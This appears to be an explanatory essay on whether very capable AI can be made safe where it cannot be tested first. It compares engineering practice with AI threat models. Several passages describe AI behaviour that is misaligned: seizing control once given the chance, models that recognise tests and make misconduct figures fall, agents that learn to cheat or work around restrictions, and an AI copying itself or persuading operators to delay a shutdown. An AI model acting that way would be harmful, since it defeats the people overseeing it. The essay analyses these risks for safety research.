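Weather models have also done better in some recent tests. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined three leading AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models outperformed a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. Their training data included strong cyclones, so the result doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues. It suggests that severe weather itself is not the difficulty, and that developers can do a lot by including severe cases in the training data.

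Behaviour can also be better in use than in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect accounts of the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions. These results are reassuring about the six models, but they cast some doubt on the tests, which were meant to show how agents behave in real use.

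Understanding a system doesn't guarantee that it will work in new conditions. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch. Its guidance software came from the smaller Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One routine converted a measure of the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the guidance computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same software and had just failed in the same way.

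People had written every line of that program, and Newton's laws were enough to calculate the rocket's speed. The official inquiry found that the programmers had protected some conversions against numbers that were too large, but not this one. They had reasoned that the remaining numbers were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true for Ariane 4, but nobody had repeated the check for Ariane 5's flight path.

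## Can AI be made safe where it cannot be tested first?

Engineers could have found the Ariane 5 fault by running the guidance software on the new rocket's planned flight path before launch. Developers of a very capable AI may have no comparable test. If the danger is that the AI will seize control once it has a real chance to, nobody can safely test for that by giving it the chance. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, concludes that only a deep understanding of such a system could make it safe.

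### What high-reliability engineers do

From 2015 to 2021 Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument package for the Sun's outer atmosphere. He describes their methods in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (February 2026), though he did early-stage design himself and doesn't call himself an expert on them.

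The engineers start by writing down exactly what the device must do and what heat, vibration and other stresses it will meet. They then build models that predict the whole device's performance from the properties of its parts. They test the device and compare its measured performance with the predictions, because a pass or fail alone would leave out most of the information. In an invented example, a beam may sag by up to 20 millimetres, the model predicts 12, and the test shows 15. The beam passes, but it sags a quarter more than predicted, and the engineers need to know why before they trust the model in conditions they can't test.

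Byrnes's argument about AI then runs as follows:

1. A system that has to work the first time in a very new situation needs a specification, a known environment and models that have correctly predicted test data.
2. The most valuable AI would found and run new businesses by itself, and nobody can specify in advance what it should do. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist.
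3. Nobody can safely rehearse the conditions that matter most, in which many such AIs are spreading, inventing technologies and able to entrench their power for good.
4. Developers therefore need an understanding deep enough to predict what the AI will do in those conditions.

He thinks the specification would have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, and says he doesn't know how to write such a specification. He also doubts that any existing AI company has the skill, culture or time for this kind of engineering.

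His example of success is the Parker Solar Probe, which NASA launched in 2018. His colleagues' component worked the first time it entered the Sun's corona, although nobody could try it there beforehand. They could calculate much of what it would face. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so at r million kilometres from the Sun's centre:

intensity compared with Earth = (150 / r)²

On the probe's first close pass, at about 25 million kilometres, sunlight was 36 times as strong as at Earth. By December 2024 the probe had come within 7 million kilometres, where sunlight is about 470 times as strong. The orbits tightened over six years, so the engineers could compare each pass with their predictions before the next, but they could not have repaired the heat shield if the first pass had gone badly.

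Other probes failed even though their designers knew the relevant physics. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) describes two. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when controllers sent new battery software in 1982. The update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive a correction. Good theory made these missions possible, but even a deep understanding of an AI would not guarantee success on the first try.

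### Alchemy and the first real try

Yudkowsky and Soares titled chapter 11 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) "An Alchemy, Not a Science". They use "alchemy" in much the same sense as Rahimi did in 2017, but they draw the harsher conclusion that nobody should build a superhuman AI in this state of knowledge. They still expect a "chemistry" of AI to be possible one day. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, they point out that people understand fire even though they can't predict which ember will fly off a log first.

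*A Closer Look at Before and After* argues mainly that the alignment developers give an AI while it is too weak to kill everyone, and can still be tested, has to carry over to when it has the opportunity to do so. The problem resembles testing whether a co-worker would make a safe dictator by letting him rule a small town. His behavior there is a poor test of how he would behave with an army, because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away.

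Developers could try to test an AI by fooling it into believing that it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to be fooled is different from one that has built a real weapon and understands it in detail. A developer with a good theory of cognition could argue that the two would respond alike, but that theory would be untested on an AI that could really take over.

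They add that even an excellent theory can fail in this way. Newton's mechanics had a long record of success before anyone found its limits. At 30 kilometres a second, roughly the Earth's speed around the Sun, it gives an object's kinetic energy correctly to within one part in 100 million. At half the speed of light, the true kinetic energy is 24 percent higher than Newton's figure. Engineers who had only his theory would have given an interstellar probe too little fuel to reach that speed.

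Read strictly, this objection rules out relying on any theory in new conditions, so it would have ruled out the Parker probe. The probe had never been in the corona, but scientists had tested the laws of heat and radiation over a range that included the corona's conditions and was far wider than any one device would meet. By contrast, nobody had tested Newton's theory at half the speed of light. An AI developer would need a theory of motives that had been tested over a range that includes the AI's new situation, and nobody has one.

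The argument also assumes that a misaligned AI could take over. A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI's takeover would succeed, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. If AIs remain weak enough for people to stop them, developers will get more than one try.

### Would a bomb ignite the air?

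Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. They couldn't test this with a bomb, since a test that went wrong would have killed everyone. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Emil Konopinski showed before the first nuclear test in July 1945 that the atmosphere could not ignite this way.

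Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument in a 1946 report. Hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation. The fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses, so they calculated:

safety factor = energy lost / energy gained

They made assumptions that favoured ignition and found that the factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that, however hot the air became, "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started." The factor's lowest value was about 1.6, close to the 1.5 required of an airliner, but it occurred at around 100 billion degrees, far hotter than any bomb they were considering could make the air.

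This is the S < R condition again, and it includes a "for every" claim that no series of tests could have established. Byrnes uses the case to make that point. Someone who fears that a bomb of a certain size will ignite the atmosphere learns little from setting off one a tenth as large, then one a fifth as large, and seeing that the air doesn't catch fire.

The calculation was less certain than its result suggests. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes that the 1946 report allowed a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than the analysis assumed. Konopinski and his colleagues also said that their argument lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and wanted more work done. The physicist Arthur Compton was later reported as saying that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a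 million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. It is hard to see how any calculation could have produced that number, because a ratio of 1.6 is not a probability and most of the remaining risk lay in the chance that the analysis was wrong. In 1954, the same laboratory overlooked the effect of lithium-7 on the yield of Castle Bravo.

But the physicists did know which two amounts of energy to compare. Nobody has found a similar pair of quantities for an AI's motives. A developer can't calculate how much temptation an AI will face and how much it can resist, so they can't leave a margin between the two.

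### Write down what it should do

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks people worried about AI catastrophe have been wrong to reject ordinary safety practice. In posts from 2021 and 2022, which Byrnes quotes, he called this one of the dumbest mistakes very smart people have made. He wanted developers to write a proper specification, with hundreds of pages on how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error was acceptable. He later led OpenAI's mission alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company has since disbanded the team and made him its "chief futurist".

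One commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that companies already write such documents for chatbots. The documents describe what a model should do when someone asks about weapons, an illness or whether the model is conscious, and they grow as models become more capable. They are useful because testers need to know what a failure is before they can count failures.

Byrnes doesn't think a long list of prohibitions would help, though he accepts that a specification could take that form instead of describing how to run a company. A clever AI that follows only the letter of the rules will find loopholes, however long the list is, while one that follows their spirit would need only a single rule against doing bad things. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will follow rules in either way.

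The second half of this goes too far. Well-meaning people still need detailed rules. A new nurse, for example, has to learn the safe dose of a drug, and a specification can give the same kind of guidance to an AI that is trying to help. The first half assumes that the AI treats rules as obstacles. Some current agents sometimes do, and have worked around restrictions when they couldn't finish a task, but others have reported faulty tests instead of exploiting them. Achiam's proposal therefore depends on the AI wanting to comply, while Byrnes's objection depends on it wanting to get around the rules. Developers have no theory that predicts which to expect.

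Another commenter suggested a more modest goal, such as making a model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track. The car may be extremely reliable there and still fail in cold rain at high speed. He thinks language models can be made reliable at a particular job in a particular setting but are much less robust when the setting changes.

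### Release it gradually

OpenAI's main answer is to release AI in stages. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company describes AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems and says developers can learn from each how to make the next one safe. Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's research on aligning language models, makes a related objection to Yudkowsky. As quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, he says Yudkowsky confuses the claim that the first critical try has to succeed with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Christiano thinks experiments can provide a great deal of useful feedback.

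Byrnes replies that whether AI improves slowly or suddenly, a test environment will differ enormously from a world with millions of fast, highly capable AIs that cooperate and keep learning. Yudkowsky compares the gradual approach to France's position in 1940. The German army crossed the border gradually, one battalion after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences after seeing the first.

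Small steps can give warning if something measurable deteriorates before the failure. At Tacoma Narrows, the bridge's twisting died away in light winds and grew in strong ones. Suppose instruments on such a bridge show that each swing is 6 percent smaller than the last in a wind of 20 miles an hour, 4.5 percent smaller at 25 and 3 percent smaller at 30. If that trend continues in a straight line, the swings will stop shrinking at 40, and engineers can close the bridge well before the wind reaches that speed. Test pilots use a similar method to find the speed at which an aircraft's wings would start to flutter.

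A record showing only that the bridge was still standing would have given no warning, and Byrnes's series of small bombs provides the same kind of record. If developers have a warning measurement like the bridge's shrinking swings, gradual release is safer than Byrnes allows. Without one, it is much less safe than OpenAI suggests. Developers could track how often models break rules or try to avoid monitoring. But a model that recognises tests might make those numbers fall while the danger rises, whereas wind can't manipulate measurements of a bridge. OpenAI assumes that serious problems will first appear in a mild and visible form. Many have so far, but nobody has shown that this holds for an AI with a reason to hide them.

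In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and are especially cautious where mistakes can kill. They distinguish an AI's capability from the power that people give it. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. They conclude that an AI must behave well in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones.

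They know that an AI might behave well only until it gained power, but treat this as an engineering problem for developers to solve. They would rely on ordinary controls such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs, and on making society resilient enough to recover from failures. They doubt that machines will become so superior that such controls stop working.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Byrnes largely about what people will choose to do. Byrnes expects companies to hand over control, because an AI that can run a business by itself for years would be worth an enormous amount of money. Developments in 2026 give each side some support. Waymo spent well over a decade on its cars and still limits where they drive, while companies gave software agents access to live websites and payments within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on companies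 being cautious wherever a mistake could be irreversible.

### Control the hazards

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method that starts with the losses to prevent and the *hazards*, the system states that could lead to them. It doesn't require anyone to specify every behaviour. In an example from a commenter on Byrnes's essay, a device must never be struck by lightning. The designer can't control lightning, so the hazard is "outdoors during a thunderstorm", and the design has to keep the device out of that state.

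The next step is to map everything that controls the system, including managers and operators as well as software. For each control action, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe:

- nobody gives the command when it is needed;
- someone gives it when it is dangerous;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

In a cybersecurity test, one hazard would be that a model able to attack computers is connected to the internet. The designer could require an independent check that the connection is off before the model starts, and an analyst wouldn't have to predict which computers it would attack or why. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, so her method also catches failures in which every part does what its designers intended.

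Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to make an AI obey prohibitions reliably. The objection is weaker here, because keeping the internet connection off does not require the model to obey. But the method does assume that people can list the dangerous states and that the controls will hold against the system inside. A commenter's proposal for an isolated switch that cuts a data centre's power relies on the same assumptions. The switch is simple enough to test thoroughly, but it works only if somebody notices the danger in time and the AI has not copied itself elsewhere or persuaded the operator to wait.

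Redundancy offers another way to build a safe system from parts that aren't fully safe. A commenter who has run highly reliable computer networks notes that developers would have a whole data centre of AIs to work with. If 99.9 percent of them are aligned, the rest might be caught the way institutions catch dishonest employees. Suppose three AIs must approve each action, and each wrongly approves one dangerous action in 1,000. If their errors are independent, one dangerous action in a billion gets through, but if a tenth of the errors affect all three at once, about one in 10,000 does. Vaid's agents were far from independent, since they learned to cheat from one another. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a plan for superintelligent AIs to police each other would also have to work the first time. Redundancy is well worth having, but nobody has demonstrated the independence needed for failure rates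 as low as one in a billion.

### What learning mechanics can predict

All these replies would be stronger with even a partial understanding of how models behave in new conditions. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will eventually provide rigorous foundations for AI safety. They picture training as the motion of parameters through a space of possible networks, with gradients pushing the parameters as forces push a planet, and they want the theory to predict the path from first principles. They also want its limits to be explicit, as they are in a branch of physics.

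One of its best results concerns the *sharpness* of the loss, meaning how steeply it curves around the network's current position. In the simplest case there is one parameter θ, and the loss is ½sθ², where s is the sharpness. A training step with learning rate η then changes θ to:

(1 − ηs) × θ

If the learning rate η times the sharpness s is greater than 2, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, so training is stable only if s is below 2/η. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which the sharpness of real networks rose to about 2/η and then stayed there, because the overshooting pushed the network back towards flatter regions. With a learning rate of 0.01, a theorist can predict before training starts that the sharpness will probably settle near 200. The prediction works for several kinds of network when each step uses the full set of training data.

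The theory also predicts how to change the learning rate when a developer widens a network or uses more examples at each step. These are true predictions about untried conditions, but they concern how training will go and do not cover whether the finished model will lie.

Simon and colleagues answer several objections to their programme:

- Researchers have looked for a theory for decades without success. They reply that modern networks are recent, easy to experiment on and now attract many more scientists.
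- Today's theory covers systems far simpler than language models. They expect theories of small pieces to be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole.
- Behaviour matters more than the details of training. They reply that the field will also need a kind of psychology, which studies a model's goals and personality, alongside its physics and biology.
- The real mystery is the data. They agree that a theory of data is necessary, and want it to be part of the programme.
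- AI will work out the theory first. They reply that people overseeing an AI will still need a theory that they themselves can understand.

*Quick Paper Review* argues that the field has mostly explained facts people already knew, and that its one clear practical success, rules for scaling settings such as the learning rate, could have come from experiments or much simpler models. More seriously for safety, the programme doesn't try to work out what any particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit one. This is a fair criticism of the current theory. Engineers also needed more than thermodynamics to certify boilers, but they could at least calculate the pressure in a particular boiler.

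### Singular learning theory

Two networks can have the same loss on their training data and behave differently elsewhere. Jesse Hoogland, who leads the research group Timaeus, wants a theory that predicts which one training will produce. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Hoogland (2025) compares today's AI to steam power in 1817, when a boiler explosion on a boat at Norwich killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and also asked for research into the underlying laws. Hoogland uses the story to argue for theory, but the committee's practical advice came before thermodynamics and didn't need it.

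Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's parameters give almost the same loss. The *learning coefficient* λ measures how many. If V is the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best, then for small ε:

V is roughly proportional to ε^λ

If a network has one parameter w and its loss is w², the loss stays below 0.0001 for w between −0.01 and 0.01, and λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the range is ten times as wide, from −0.1 to 0.1, and λ is ¼. A lower λ therefore means a broader and, in this theory, simpler solution.

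An idealised learner that has seen n examples prefers the solution with the lowest *free energy*:

F ≈ n × L + λ × ln n

L is the solution's average loss. Suppose a complicated solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a λ that is 10 higher. The learner uses the simple solution until 0.01 × n exceeds 10 × ln n, at about 9,100 examples, and then switches abruptly to the complicated one. A developer who stopped testing at 5,000 examples could miss this change in how the model works.

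The theory can predict the order in which such solutions appear in small networks where researchers can measure both quantities. Hoogland acknowledges that the formula describes an ideal learner, not the training method developers use, so researchers have to check each prediction by experiment. Nobody can yet use the theory to forecast when a commercial language model will switch from one solution to another, or whether the model will be honest afterwards. Hoogland hopes developers will one day choose training data to give a model particular values, much as materials scientists design a substance with particular properties.

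### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability examines the network that a developer actually has. Its best results show what full understanding would be like. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They found that it turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

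cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

The network does only one kind of sum and had trained on under a third of the possible pairs. Someone who knows its method has scientific understanding of it in the full sense, because they can see why it gets the other pairs right. With testing alone, they would have to try each of those pairs.

Researchers can't do this for a whole language model, so they usually look for *features*, directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to ideas such as a city or a lie. If h is the list of activity values and v is the direction for a feature, then h · v measures how strongly the feature is present, and a monitor can raise an alarm when the score is high. A good way to check that the feature matters is to add some of v to h and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In the discussion under the review of Simon and colleagues' paper,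 the reviewer says that at least one leading company uses methods derived from this work in its products.

Such methods can make limited predictions about new situations. Researchers have used a model's internal activity to predict part of how fine-tuning would change its answers, and to reduce the resulting bad behaviour. But a monitor trained on lies in the laboratory might miss a lie that the network represents differently. Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection about any state that researchers induce in a test. A more capable successor might also represent things differently from the model that was tested.

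Simon and colleagues report that the field has split into an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanation of networks, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted fixes. The pragmatic work is closer to engineering adequacy. An alarm that catches most lies is useful without a complete theory, as long as nobody treats its silence as proof of honesty.

### What a proof covers

Formal proof gives the strongest predictions about untried conditions, because a proof can cover every input. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs that it found. People had earlier spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. One of the new proofs, for a RISC-V chip library, shows that certain test programs built from the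 library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

A proof can establish what no amount of testing could, but people still have to check what the proved statement leaves out. A program can be free of memory errors and still calculate the wrong answer, and a proof that assumes a number will stay small no longer applies when a faster rocket makes that number large.

The same method is easy to apply to one unit of a neural network but much harder to apply to the whole network. If a unit calculates 2x − 3y and both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the output must lie between −1.5 and −0.5. A computer can pass such limits from layer to layer, but they usually widen as they go, and in a large network they soon become too wide to rule anything out. Researchers have proved useful limits for small networks, showing for instance that tiny changes to a picture can't alter the label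 the network gives it. For a language model, they would also need a mathematical definition of the property they want to prove, and nobody has one for honesty or for not wanting power.

Developers can instead prove properties of the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that decides which files it may open. This supports Leveson's approach because the proof holds however the model behaves, as long as the proof's assumptions about the hardware and the people are correct. The method works best for an AI that can act in only a few ways, such as one that only submits proofs to a checker. An AI that runs a company has to sign contracts, hire people and send money. A proof that it can't send an unauthorised payment would not show whether the payments its owners had authorised were wise.
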